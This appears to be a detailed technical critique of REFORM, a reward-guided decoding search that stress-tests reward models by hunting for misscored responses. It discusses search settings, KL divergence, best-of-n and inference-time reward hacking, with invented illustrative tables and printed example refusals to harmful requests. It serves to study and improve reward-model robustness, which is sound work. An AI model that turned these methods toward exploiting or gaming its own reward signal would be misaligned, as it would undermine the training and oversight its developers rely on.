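| "against" | 0.02 | 0.8 | 2.76 | 4.71 | −7.02 |
| "a" | 0.01 | 0.9 | 3.20 | 5.51 | **−8.31** |

On the partial score alone, the search picks "ILLEGAL". With the minus sign, it still picks "ILLEGAL" until α exceeds about 0.69, which is the difference between the two partial scores (2) divided by the difference between the log-probabilities (2.89). Above that, it picks "illegal", as the policy would have done on its own. The weight of 1.5 in ARGS corresponds to an α of 1/1.5, or 0.67, so a reward-lowering version of ARGS with that setting would narrowly pick "ILLEGAL".

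With the plus sign and α = 2, the rule picks "a", the least likely candidate. That token also has the second-highest partial score, so it is a bad choice for both fluency and finding failures. Anyone who implemented the equation with the plus sign and got garbled text would naturally raise α to improve fluency, which would make the text worse.

The right value of α also depends on how spread out and how noisy the reward model's scores are. If one model's scores are typically twice as far apart as another's, α must be twice as large for the same balance. In the example, an error of 2 points in the partial score of "ILLEGAL" would be enough to decide the step at any α below 0.69, and jumps of that size from one token to the next were common in some of the models Nikulkov tested.

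### The code listing

The code in the appendix of Pathmanathan and Huang doesn't follow equation 6 with either sign. Its beta parameter, set to 0.05, may be meant as α, but the listing never uses it. The code instead combines the policy and the reward using the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. Softmax divides each number by a temperature, raises e to the result, and divides by the total. A lower temperature gives the largest number a greater share of the probability.

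For false negatives, the listing handles each step as follows:

1. It takes the policy's probabilities for the top five tokens and puts them through a softmax, although they are already probabilities.
2. It reverses the sign of the five partial scores and puts them through a softmax too, so that a lower reward gives a higher value.
3. It adds the two results for each token and applies softmax again.
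4. It draws one of the five tokens at random with the resulting probabilities.

More likely tokens get a higher total, so the code is consistent with the minus sign, at least in direction. The listing sets the temperature to 0.6 for the component that applies these softmaxes, but it doesn't include that component's code. If every softmax in the four steps uses 0.6, the example above gives the values in this table. For comparison, the last column applies the formula of Mudgal and colleagues to the same numbers, with the reward reversed and λ = 1.

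| Candidate | Value from the policy | Value from the reward | Sum | Chance under the listing | Chance under the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "illegal" | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 22% | 67% |
| "ILLEGAL" | 0.13 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 43% | 28% |
| "dangerous" | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 12% | 2% |
| "against" | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 12% | 2% |
| "a" | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 11% | 1% |

Under the listing, about 35% of draws go to the last three tokens, which are neither likely nor low in reward, compared with only 5% under the formula. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1 would spread the listing's draws even more evenly, and just over half would go to those three tokens.

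There are two reasons for this. First, a softmax over numbers between 0 and 1 removes most of the differences between them. The policy gives "illegal" 90 times the probability of "a", but after the first step its value is only 4.4 times as high. Second, the listing adds the two values, while the formula multiplies the policy's probability by a factor for the reward. Multiplying keeps a token with a tiny probability improbable unless its reward is exceptional, whereas adding barely penalizes it for its low probability.

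The choice stays random even when one token is clearly best. At a temperature of 0.6, no token has more than a 74% chance of being picked, however high its policy probability and however low its reward, and each of the five has at least a 6.5% chance. So in a response of 100 tokens, at least 26 on average will not be the token with the highest total. In the earlier example, the policy gives "al" a probability of 99.6% after "illeg", but the listing picks it only 35% of the time if the five partial scores are equal.

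This offers a second explanation for the misspelt words in REFORM's examples, since some may have been picked by chance and not because they lowered the reward. Random selection also weakened the effect of the reward in ARGS, where the average reward was 6.56 when Khanov and colleagues drew tokens at random and 6.87 when they always took the best one. However, their random version followed its formula much more closely, because it applied softmax only once, to the combined score.

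The experiments may not have used exactly this code. For example, the listing has no stopping rule. It keeps writing until it reaches 512 tokens, or until prompt and response together reach 1,024, even if the policy proposes ending the response earlier. The refusal to attack the bank is only about 50 words long, so the text was probably either cut afterwards or generated by a version that stops. If the rest of the code is accurate, though, REFORM's published results come from a noisier search than equation 6 describes. A search that followed the equation might find lower rewards, more natural text, or both, but testing that would require a new experiment.

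### Computing cost

The search needs K reward evaluations for every token it generates. With K = 5 and 512 tokens, that is 2,560 per response. The listing also scores the response at each step before adding any candidate, then discards the result, so it actually makes six calls per token, or 3,072 in total. Best-of-N sampling needs one evaluation per finished response.

Pathmanathan and Huang search only from the 5% of training pairs with the lowest loss, which keeps the number of evaluations manageable. This is about 2,100 pairs in the Anthropic data. One search per pair for each class of response would take about 11 million useful evaluations if every response were 512 tokens long.

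How long this takes depends on the size of the reward model. Rashid and colleagues estimate that scoring ten candidates per token adds 4.3 times the computation of ordinary generation when the language model is GPT2-large and the reward model is DeBERTa-v3-large. With the same reward model and the larger Llama-2-7B as the language model, it adds only 0.47 times the computation of ordinary generation. Khanov and colleagues report that ARGS with ten candidates took 1.9 times as long as greedy decoding on OPT-2.7B.

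REFORM uses Mistral 7B for both the policy and the reward model, so each reward evaluation takes about as much compute as generating a token. A search with five candidates therefore takes roughly six times as much compute as ordinary generation. With the same compute, a developer could sample three ordinary responses from the policy, score each once and keep the lowest-scoring one.

The estimate assumes, as Khanov and colleagues do in their analysis of ARGS, that both models store their calculations for the text so far and process only the new token. REFORM's listing instead passes the whole prompt and response so far through both models at every step. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a response of 512, the reward model processes about 910,000 tokens to score the candidates, compared with about 2,700 if it stored its calculations. The difference in running time would be smaller, because a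 graphics processor handles many tokens at once, but storing the calculations would still be the easiest way to speed up the search.

A reward model that scores every possible next token in a single call can reduce the number of evaluations. In a 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues, such a model cut the average time to write a summary from 19.4 seconds to 2.99. In a failure search, such a model could guide the choice of tokens, but the reward model under test would still have to score the finished response.

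Scoring longer pieces of text would also help. In the blockwise version of controlled decoding, the policy generates several continuations of a fixed length, and the method keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. With five 16-token continuations at a time, a 512-token response needs 160 evaluations instead of 2,560. The policy has to generate five times as much text, so total compute may not fall. But the scored text would end mid-word at most once every 16 tokens, and the policy would generate each continuation normally, which should prevent most of the broken spelling.

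## Setting search strength against naturalness

A stronger search changes the reward more but produces text further from what the policy would normally write. Four settings control the strength of REFORM's search: the number of candidates K, the weight α on the policy's probabilities, the temperature, and the maximum response length.

### What each setting does

K determines how far down the policy's token ranking the search may go. With K = 1, the search is greedy decoding. Raising K adds candidates without removing any, so the lowest partial score among them at a given step can only fall or stay the same. The final reward may still rise, because choosing a different token changes the context for every later step.

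The weight α sets the trade-off between reward and likelihood. Under equation 6, the search picks an unlikely token over a likely one only if the unlikely token's partial score is lower by more than α times the difference between their log-probabilities. In the "illeg" example, "al" has a probability of 99.6% and the fifth candidate 0.01%, so their log-probabilities differ by 9.2. The fifth candidate's partial score must therefore be lower by more than 9.2 points with α = 1, and by more than 0.92 points with α = 0.1. At a high α, increasing K has little effect, because the search won't pick the added tokens.

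Temperature matters only when the search samples tokens, as REFORM's code listing does. In the listing, it also changes how reward and likelihood combine, assuming that all three softmaxes use the same temperature. At temperatures near zero, the policy's most likely token gets a value close to 1 from the policy, and the lowest-scoring token gets a value close to 1 from the reward. If these are different tokens, their totals are nearly equal, and the listing picks each about half the time. Lowering the temperature therefore doesn't make the listing equivalent to equation 6.

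A longer response gives the search more steps at which to depart from the policy. In 63% of the 100-token responses in the earlier example, the search could choose at least one token that would turn a good response into a bad one. At 512 tokens, the listing's maximum, the figure would be 99.4%. But a very short limit cuts responses off mid-sentence, and that alone may lower their reward. A sensible limit is a little above the length of the policy's ordinary responses and still lets the policy stop earlier.

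### Why REFORM uses five candidates

Pathmanathan and Huang set K to 5 when searching for both false negatives and false positives. They observed that with K at 10 or more, the search found false positives for more prompts, but the text was less readable. They stayed at 5 to keep meaningless responses out of the training data.

That is their only finding on the trade-off. They state it in an appendix, without a curve or numbers for how many more failures the search found or how much less readable the text became. They don't say how a larger K affected the search for false negatives, and they report no comparison of different values of α.

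The observation is plausible, but the random selection in the listing may explain part of it. At a temperature of 0.6, the listing picks even a clearly best token at most 74% of the time with K = 5 and 49% with K = 10. If the partial scores are equal, the same increase in K lowers the chance of "al" after "illeg" from 35% to 15%, so broken words would become much more common even if the reward had no influence.

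A search that followed equation 6 would penalise the sixth to tenth candidates for their low probability, so it might work much better with K = 10. If so, the limit of 5 is due more to the code than to the method.

Lost readability also matters more when searching for false negatives than for false positives. A reward model should give gibberish a low score, so garbled text can't serve as a false negative, but it is still a false positive if it scores highly.

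### What the readability score measures

REFORM's readability score, (400 − perplexity) / 400, falls steadily as GPT-2 perplexity rises.

| GPT-2 perplexity | Readability |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0.9 |
| 200 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −1.5 |
| 4,000 | −9 |

Pathmanathan and Huang chose the perplexity threshold of 400 to keep the readability score between 0 and 1, but the score is negative for any perplexity above 400, and they don't mention cutting it off at zero. Without a cut-off, one response with a perplexity of 4,000 cancels out ten with a readability of 0.9. A fall in the average could then mean that all the text got slightly worse or that a few responses turned into gibberish. Reporting the share of responses above some perplexity would distinguish the two cases.

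A more serious problem is that the formula measures the perplexity of the prompt and response together. Suppose a prompt has 60 tokens and a perplexity of 20, and a garbled response has 40 tokens and a perplexity of 800. Perplexity averages the logarithms, so the combined figure is

exp(0.6 × log 20 + 0.4 × log 800) ≈ 87

This gives a readability of 0.78, which looks fine, but the response alone would get −1. A fluent prompt can hide a garbled response, most of all when the prompt is long and the response is short. Long prompts are common in the Anthropic data, where a prompt can contain several earlier turns of a conversation.

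The remedy is to give GPT-2 the prompt as context but compute perplexity only over the response tokens. Even then, a response stuck in a loop can get a low perplexity because repeated text is easy to predict. GPT-2 was also trained almost entirely on English, so its perplexity is a poor measure of whether a refusal in Chinese is fluent.

### Measuring the departure from the policy

Readability describes the text that comes out. Search strength is about the process, and researchers usually measure it by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y and q(y) the probability that the search returns it. Then

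KL(q ‖ π) = the average of log(q(y) / π(y)) over the responses that the search returns

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the search changes nothing, the divergence is 0. If every response it returns is ten times as likely under the search as under the policy, the divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

The simplest way to search is to sample n whole responses from the policy and keep the one with the lowest reward. This is best-of-n sampling with the reward reversed, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* gives the formula for its divergence:

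KL = log n − (n − 1) / n

For n = 16 this is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. The true divergence can be lower when the policy often generates the same response, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives a bound that accounts for this. If the policy generates the selected response half the time, the bound is log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

A search that always takes the best-scoring token returns the same response every time, so q(y) is 1 and the divergence is −log π(y). If that response has 100 tokens and the policy gave each a probability of 0.2, the divergence is 100 × log 5, or about 161 nats. To reach the same divergence by sampling whole responses and keeping the best-scoring one, a developer would need about 2 × 10⁷⁰ samples.

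| How the search produces a 100-token response | KL divergence, at most | Any one response becomes at most this many times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest of 16 whole responses | 1.84 | 16 |
| Lowest of 1,000 whole responses | 5.9 | 1,000 |
| Lowest of five 16-token continuations, seven times in a row | 5.7 | 78,125 |
| Greedy decoding, each token at 0.9 | 10.5 | about 38,000 |
| Fixed path, each token at 0.2 | 161 | about 8 × 10⁶⁹ |

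The row for greedy decoding shows why these figures should not be read as a measure of strangeness. Greedy decoding ignores the reward and writes the policy's most likely tokens, yet it has a higher divergence than the lowest of 1,000 samples because it always returns the same text. Likewise, tokens with a probability of 0.2 give a perplexity of 5 under the policy, which is quite ordinary. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* advises against using KL divergence to compare different methods of optimisation. Some changes to a policy increase the divergence without affecting the reward, and a well-chosen change can alter its behaviour a lot while adding little divergence.

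The fixed path's divergence has no useful limit. The path might consist of ordinary tokens, or it might include "rabbbiath". The code listing picks at random, so it diverges less than a fixed path would, but still quickly. In the earlier example with "illegal" and "ILLEGAL", its choice adds 1.3 nats of divergence at one step, while the formula of Mudgal and colleagues adds 0.28 with the same numbers. Two such steps in the listing add more divergence than keeping the lowest of 16 complete responses.

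### Keeping the lowest of n responses

The last column of the table shows why lowest-of-n is the gentler search. Each of the n responses is an ordinary sample from the policy, so the chance of returning a given kind of response is at most n times the policy's chance of writing it. If the policy writes garbled text once in 10,000 responses, lowest-of-16 returns garbled text for at most 16 prompts in 10,000 on average, even if the reward model always scores it lowest.

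The same limit helps preserve the class of the response. Suppose the policy begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 0.4% of the time. If we draw 16 samples per prompt, at least one will begin that way for about 6% of such prompts. A token-by-token search can choose "Sure" on every prompt where it is among the five most likely tokens.

Lowest-of-n also doesn't need partial scores or token probabilities, so it works with a service that returns only finished text. But by the earlier estimate for two 7B models, sampling and scoring 16 responses takes about five times as much computation as one token-by-token search with K = 5.

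Sampling from the policy misses rare failures. If the policy writes one kind of false negative once in 10,000 responses, 16 samples per prompt include one for only 0.16% of prompts, and it takes about 6,900 samples to have an even chance of finding one. A refusal with several broken words, like the examples in REFORM, may be too improbable for sampling ever to produce. Sampling could find refusals in Chinese if the policy writes them 1% of the time, since 16 samples would then include one for 15% of prompts.

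Very low rewards are also rare among ordinary samples. In the earlier illustration with narrowed candidates, about 0.4% of responses scored at least 3 points below average. Lowest-of-16 sampling would find such a response for about 6% of prompts, and lowest-of-1,000 would find one for more than 95%.

Lowest-of-n misses rare responses. This matters little if the reward model will score only the policy's own text during PPO, but it makes lowest-of-n a poor test for a reward model that will filter text from other sources.

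A search over blocks lies between the two. Each choice among five 16-token continuations adds at most 0.81 nats of KL divergence, for a total of at most 5.7 over a 100-token response. The search can combine several mildly unusual passages that would rarely occur together in one sample.

### What research on over-optimisation adds

Most research on search strength concerns the opposite problem, in which a developer wants good responses and the search finds the reward model's mistakes by accident. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made the first careful measurements of this in 2022. A reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 pairs of responses in place of human raters. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90% of those labels. Best-of-n sampling and PPO then optimized responses for the smaller models' scores, while the large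 model's score, called the "gold" reward, served as the measure of true quality.

The gold reward first rose and then fell, although the smaller model's reward kept rising. For best-of-n, the curve followed

gold reward = d × (a − b × d), where d = √KL

Here a and b are constants fitted for each reward model. The curve peaks at d = a / 2b and returns to its starting value at d = a / b, where the divergence is four times as large. If quality peaks at 2 nats, the entire gain is lost by 8 nats. The formula came from experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, or about 6 nats, and correctly predicted results at 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

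The falling part of the curve is useful for finding false positives because quality drops there as reward rises. Before the peak, a higher reward tends to mean a better response, so the search partly repairs the bad responses that the flipped policy proposes. The experiments only pushed rewards up and started from an ordinary policy, so they don't show where the turning point lies for a flipped policy or whether there is one when searching for false negatives.

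In the same paper's PPO experiments, a penalty on KL divergence let the policy reach a higher reward at the same divergence, with no measurable gain in gold reward. For a developer who wants quality, the penalty is therefore little better than stopping training early. But a failure search looks for outputs whose reward exceeds their quality, and the penalty widened that gap. A penalty like α might therefore also widen the gap, rather than only weaken the search. This evidence comes from training, not decoding, and the paper warns that the result may depend on the training settings.

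#### Limits from the amount of preference data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data to the picture. In their model, the quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and developers learn about quality only from M comparisons. If a policy's divergence is at most D, its average quality can rise by no more than

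σ × √(2 × min{D, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible responses that could answer a given prompt. By symmetry, the same limit applies to how far a search can push average quality down.

For the 42,537 pairs in the Anthropic data, the logarithm is only 11.4 even with p = 1. In this model, departure beyond about 11 nats can therefore still change the reward but has no further effect on true quality. A fixed path at 161 nats is far past that point.

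In the earlier illustration, an aligned policy's responses have an average quality of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and anything above 0 counts as good. Lowest-of-16 can lower the average by at most 0.96, so its finds would still average above 1. For a search past 11 nats, the limit is 2.4, which would allow an average below 0, so the policy no longer guarantees that the finds are good on average.

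The part of the limit that depends on data is rougher than the part that depends on divergence, because it treats the quality of each response as independent of the others, whereas a real reward model generalises between similar responses. Still, the predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in results in experiments with labels from a 70-billion-parameter model and up to 300,000 comparisons.

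#### Turning points at generation time

Selecting the highest of many noisy scores favours responses that the reward model overrates, just as auctions tend to be won by bidders who overestimated the item's value. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) use the term "hacking threshold" for the search strength at which true quality starts to fall. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, first rose and then fell as ordinary best-of-N sampling used more samples.

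One remedy is to select less strictly. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n responses at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × reward). At λ = 0 all responses are equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested this on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions. When the robot responded too weakly to commands, softer selection raised the rate of safe task completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and cut safety violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. The gains were similar when the robot responded too strongly.

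A failure search should normally keep the most extreme score rather than select more softly. Softer selection works by avoiding the reward model's largest errors, which are the errors the search is meant to find. In lowest-of-n, it also wouldn't make the text more natural, since all n responses are already ordinary samples.

In a theorem about best-of-n and similar methods, Khalaf and colleagues also claim that any bounded, non-negative measure of true quality either moves in one direction as strength increases or has exactly one turning point. If they are right, tuning would be easy, because a developer could count a real failure as 1 and anything else as 0, then raise n until the average started to fall.

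As stated, the theorem is too strong. Rank the policy's responses from highest to lowest reward, and suppose that the real failures are those between 50% and 90% of the way down and those in the last 1%. The chance that lowest-of-n returns a real failure is then

(0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ) + (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

In an invented example, this is 41% for n = 1, 63% for n = 3, 30% for n = 30 and 95% for n = 300. It rises, falls and rises again, so someone who stopped at the first fall would miss most of the failures. A reward model with one mild flaw and one rare, severe flaw could produce a similar pattern, so a developer needs to test the whole range of strengths.

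### Choosing K and α

Because there is no published curve for this trade-off, a developer has to measure it for each pair of policy and reward model. The procedure below compares settings by the failures each one adds.

1. Choose perhaps 100 prompts and use the same ones for every setting. Take the best token at each step instead of drawing at random, so that chance doesn't break words.
2. Run greedy decoding without any search to get the base rate.
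3. Measure how far apart the partial scores of the candidates usually are. If the typical gap is 1 point, try α at 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, and scale these values up or down for other gaps.
4. Hold K at 5 and vary α. Then hold α at the best value and try K at 2, 5, 10 and 20. The two settings overlap, so test a few other combinations near the best one.
5. Score each finished response, measure the perplexity of the response alone, and check its class without using the tested reward model.
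6. Plot the number of confirmed failures against naturalness, with one point for each setting. Add lowest-of-16 to the same plot for comparison.

A readability limit based on the policy's own samples would be better than a fixed perplexity of 400. For example, a response could count as readable if its perplexity is at or below the 95th percentile for the policy's ordinary responses. A policy trained on untidy text would then get a looser limit than one that writes cleanly.

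These invented results for 100 prompts show how to read the plot. A "flip" is a response whose reward contradicts its intended class, whether or not the response is readable.

| Setting | Flips | Readable, confirmed failures | Added flips | Added failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, no search | 20 | 12 | – | – |
| K = 2 | 35 | 26 | 15 | 14 |
| K = 5 | 52 | 36 | 17 | 10 |
| K = 10 | 70 | 40 | 18 | 4 |
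| K = 20 | 81 | 38 | 11 | −2 |

The best choice here is K = 5. Although 57% of all flips at K = 10 are real, only 4 of the 18 added flips are, and the other 14 are unreadable or belong to the wrong class. At K = 20, the number of real flips falls because the search turns some readable flips into garbled ones.

Differences of this size can also be due to chance. With 100 prompts, the estimate of a true 40% failure rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Using the same prompts for both settings reduces the noise in the comparison, but 36 failures against 40 would still be weak evidence that K = 10 finds more. If two settings are that close, the one with more natural text is the safer choice, or the developer can test several hundred more prompts.

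The failure count at the chosen setting will also be slightly too high, since the developer picked that setting partly because it happened to find many failures on those 100 prompts. Repeating the search on new prompts, with K and α fixed in advance, gives an unbiased count.

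## Checking whether the responses found are real failures

Pathmanathan and Huang tested the search on 512 held-out examples from each of their two datasets. They measured how often the search finds a response that keeps its class, reads like ordinary text and gets a reward that contradicts its class. To limit costs, they ran only one round of sampling per example.

### REFORM's detection experiment

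The experiment compares the search with two baselines, both of which rewrite a labelled response instead of writing a new one. The first asks a large language model for "a random perturbation" of the response. The second asks it to change one named quality, such as clarity or verbosity. Each method gets three scores, meant to run from 0 to 1:

- Readability is the GPT-2 score described earlier.
- Appropriateness is how well the new response keeps the class of the original, as judged by a large language model.
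- Misspecification is the share of examples on which the new response produces a flip.

The first preprint and the workshop version use only Gemini to judge appropriateness. The later preprint adds GPT-4 to reduce the risk that the result depends on one model's bias.

Pathmanathan and Huang report that the search did better than both baselines on false negatives. On false positives, they call its results reasonable compared with the baselines, but for some prompts it found no bad response that scored above the preferred one. They attribute this to keeping K at 5.

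These results appear as radar charts, with one axis per score and no printed numbers. The average improvement of 35% to 45% in the ACL version's abstract is in the reward model's robustness after retraining, not in how often the search succeeds. The workshop version covers both the Mistral and the Qwen reward models, but the captions of its detection charts don't include the dataset or the reward model. The clearest evidence about the search on Qwen is therefore four printed cases.

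With 512 examples, a true success rate of 70% has a standard error of only 2 percentage points, so the sample is large enough. Sampling only once per prompt is more of a limitation, because it can't distinguish between two kinds of reward model. If the reward model has a weakness on every prompt and the search finds it 70% of the time, three attempts would find a failure for 97% of prompts. If it has a weakness on only 70% of prompts and the search always finds it, three attempts would still find failures for only 70%.

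### What the baselines were asked to do

Under the published prompt for attribute-based rewriting, the language model must rewrite the preferred response to be a worse answer than the non-preferred one. If the rewrite succeeds, its reward should fall, so the low score is correct and not a false negative. The instruction is reversed for non-preferred responses, so a rewrite that scores above the preferred response may deserve the higher score.

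Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that some rewrites of this kind may keep the response's class and others may not. They use the baseline to show that methods that ignore the reward model miss many of its failures. But the baseline was instructed to change the quality of a response, so it is a weak comparison for testing whether responses keep their class.

The paper's appendix shows results for each attribute separately, with eight attributes in one set of charts and six in the other. The main charts show a single result for the whole method, and the paper doesn't explain how it combines the attribute results. This could matter a lot, because if each of eight rewrites had an independent 20% chance of a flip, the average success rate would be 20%, but at least one rewrite would succeed on 83% of examples.

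The random baseline produces one rewrite with no information about rewards. Its prompt also allows only English text and common punctuation, which rules out the refusals in Chinese that the search found with Qwen.

According to the workshop version, the search beats such baselines "at equal budget". Equal budget probably means one finished response per example, since the search needs far more reward evaluations than a rewrite does. Unlike the search, the baselines need calls to a larger language model. The search also starts from a policy trained to write preferred responses, while the baselines start from a response in the dataset. If the search does better, the reason could be the reward guidance, the extra computation or the policy.

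### The printed false negatives

The workshop version shows five false negatives, two for Mistral and three for Qwen. All five are refusals, and each scores below a labelled response that at least partly answers the request. How convincing these examples are depends on whether the reward is supposed to measure harmlessness alone or overall quality, so the last two columns give a verdict on each case under both readings, in that order.

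| Request | Refusal's reward | Non-preferred response's reward | Harmlessness alone | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a bank (Mistral) | −1.21 | 2.08 | Failure | Probably a failure |
| Shampoo prank (Mistral) | −3.56 | 0.73 | Failure | Unclear |
| Dark web address (Qwen) | −3.94 | 2.83 | Probably a failure | Low score probably deserved |
| Sell LSD to a police officer (Qwen) | −0.60 | 1.23 | Failure | Probably a failure |
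| Loan fraud (Qwen) | −3.15 | 2.94 | Failure | Unclear |

The refusal to help attack a bank is the best of the Mistral cases. It contains misspellings, but it opens with "No you shouldn't try" and explains that the attack is illegal, while the non-preferred response suggests several ways to carry it out.

The shampoo case is weaker because the question has harmless answers, such as the glitter suggested in the preferred response. The non-preferred response includes an ingredient that might cause an allergic reaction, so a refusal is safer. But this refusal rambles, apologises for any offence and ends with "You can always ask a different question." Someone judging overall quality could reasonably rank either response first.

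In the dark web case, the refusal's low reward may well be right. The user asks for a website, and the non-preferred response names software that gives access and warns about malicious content. The refusal says "I can provide you no website for the DARK WEB", suggests that access is illegal, then names the Tor browser anyway and continues for several sentences about risks and authorities. It is longer and more confused than the response it is supposed to outscore, and not obviously safer.

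For both reward models, the more convincing cases have the smaller gaps in reward. The bank refusal scores 3.29 points below the non-preferred response, and the shampoo refusal 4.29. Among the Qwen cases, the LSD refusal scores 1.83 points below, the half-nonsensical loan refusal 6.09 and the dark web refusal 6.77. This fits the earlier argument that an extreme score usually reflects some real lack of quality. Five cases selected by the researchers can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to present the largest gaps as the best examples.

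#### Why the refusals score badly

You can't tell from a printed case which feature of the response lowered its reward. The bank refusal differs from the labelled responses in at least four ways: it refuses, is much shorter, has capitals in odd places and is full of spelling mistakes. A simple test is to correct only the spelling and capitals, then score the response again.

If the corrected refusal scores 3, the reward model was penalizing only the untidy text. If it still scores about −1, the reward model penalizes the refusal itself. The second problem is much more serious for a developer who plans to train a policy with this reward model, because it also affects clean refusals.

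Another printed example gives a little evidence about the effect of capitals. A language model capitalised selected words in a prompt and its preferred response, and the reward fell by about 2 points, from 1.71 to −0.34, although the wording stayed the same. If capitals lowered the bank refusal's reward by the same amount, it would score about 0.8 without them. That is still below 2.08, so spelling, length or the refusal itself would have to account for the remaining difference.

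### Whether garbled text deserves a penalty

Nearly everyone would prefer a correctly spelt refusal to a misspelt one, so a reward model for overall quality should give the misspelt refusal a lower score. The open question is whether the penalty should be large enough to put that refusal below a response that helps with a crime.

A reward model for harmlessness alone need not penalise spelling errors if a reader can still understand the refusal. Where the text is unintelligible, as in parts of the loan refusal, it no longer works as a warning, but it doesn't help anyone commit the fraud either.

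In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues trained reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same text. On one difficult subset of RewardBench, this roughly halved the drop in performance when inputs were transformed. Similar scores are easier to justify for paraphrases than for REFORM's responses, because two well-written versions of one answer can be equally good. A refusal with broken words means the same as a clean one but is harder to read, so it should not get an identical score if the reward represents overall quality.

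REFORM uses two standards without reconciling them. Its reward models were trained on annotators' choices between whole responses, and in the bank example the annotators had only compliant responses to choose from. But the class check scores only harm, so a reward model could reproduce the annotators' preferences and still fail it. If the annotators preferred detailed help to refusals, the low score for a refusal comes from the data, and fitting the same data better wouldn't remove it. A developer would still want to know about the low score, but would need new labels to fix it.

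Comparing the two responses directly avoids some of this difficulty. For a possible false negative, a rater judges whether the found response or the non-preferred one is better, under a stated standard. This is the same comparison that the reward model may have gotten wrong. The rater doesn't have to decide whether a misspelt refusal is "preferred" in the abstract. Raters might still disagree about the shampoo case, and if they do, it shouldn't count as an unambiguous failure.

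### How the language models judged class

For the class check, Gemini and GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of a response from 1 to 5. A response that declines the request gets 1, and one that fully carries out a harmful request gets 5. The prompt template comes from Qi et al. (2023), which Pathmanathan and Huang cite as evidence that ratings made with it agree with human ratings. They set the temperature to 0 so that the ratings don't vary at random.

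The judge's template describes the user's instruction as one "that the model should not comply with". This description fits the request to attack a bank but not every prompt. For example, a flat refusal to answer the shampoo question would get the best possible rating, even though the question has harmless answers. Using GPT-4 as a second judge doesn't solve this problem, because both judges receive the same instructions.

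A second difficulty is converting the harmfulness rating to appropriateness. Pathmanathan and Huang base appropriateness on how close the new response's rating is to that of the original labelled response, but they don't give the exact formula. The simplest version would divide the difference between the two ratings by 4, the largest possible difference, and subtract the result from 1.

The table below applies that version to four of the printed cases. The ratings are estimates based on the template's wording, because the paper doesn't give the judges' actual ratings.

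| Case | Original response | Found response | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a bank, false negative | 5 (complies) | 1 (refuses) | 0 |
| Sell LSD, false negative | 1 (advises against) | 1 (refuses) | 1 |
| Steal personal data, false positive | 5 (complies) | 5 (complies) | 1 |
| Make a partner feel inferior, false positive | 1 (advises against) | 5 (recommends abuse) | 0 |

The bank refusal gets an appropriateness score of 0, the lowest possible, because it is much *less* harmful than the preferred response. The response that recommends abuse is the most convincing false positive in the paper, but it also gets 0. The stolen-data response, a doubtful false positive, gets the highest possible score.

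The measure therefore scores a new response by its similarity to the original response, not by whether it belongs to the same class. When both labelled responses are rated 5, a new response rated 5 is equally close to both, so the measure can't distinguish the classes. If REFORM's average appropriateness is high, either cases like the bank refusal are rare or the researchers calculated the score differently from their description.

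### Flips and true failures

Pathmanathan and Huang describe misspecification as how often "a class-appropriate response" gets a reward that contradicts its class. But the formula in their appendix has no condition on class:

M = (number of examples where r(x, y₊′) < r(x, y₋)) / N

The flip metric counts every flip, including those in which the search produced a bad response and the reward model correctly gave it a low score. The appropriateness score is an average over all responses, flipped or not. A radar chart with high values on both axes therefore doesn't show how many responses both flipped and were appropriate.

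Suppose that 80% of responses keep their class and 70% flip. If the 20% that lost their class all flipped, only 50% of responses are true failures. If none of them flipped, all 70% are. In general, with A as the share that keep their class and J as the share that pass both tests, the limits are

max(0, A + M − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, M)

When the search looks for false negatives, the joint rate is probably near its lower limit of 50%. If flips were equally common among responses that kept their class and those that lost it, the joint rate would be 80% of 70%, or 56%. But a reward model that is better than chance gives bad responses lower rewards on average, so flips should be more common among the responses that lost their class, which would put the joint rate between 50% and 56%. At 50%, the reward model would be right in two of every seven flips.

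Adding a third test, readability, widens the range. If 85% of responses passed it, the share that passed all three tests could be anywhere from 35% to 70%.

REFORM's charts don't support even these limits, because appropriateness is an average of graded scores, not a share of responses. An average of 0.8 could mean that 80% of responses got full marks and the rest got 0, or that 20% got full marks and the rest got 0.75 because they moved by one point on the judge's scale. In the second case, the joint rate would be at most 20% if only full marks counted as keeping the class. Readability is also an average, so the share of readable responses is unknown too.

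Pathmanathan and Huang could have reported the joint rate without a new experiment. They had a class score and a reward for every response, so they only needed to count the responses that passed both tests.

### Failures that need no search

The original reward models failed to score the preferred response higher in roughly a third of the held-out pairs (188 of 512 for Anthropic and 160 of 512 for BeaverTails).

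From this we can work out how a method that returns the preferred response unchanged would score. Its misspecification would be 0.37 on the Anthropic data and 0.31 on BeaverTails, assuming the detection experiment used the same samples. Its appropriateness would be 1, and its readability would be that of ordinary responses. A method that returned the non-preferred response unchanged would find as many "false positives". A useful search has to do clearly better than these methods.

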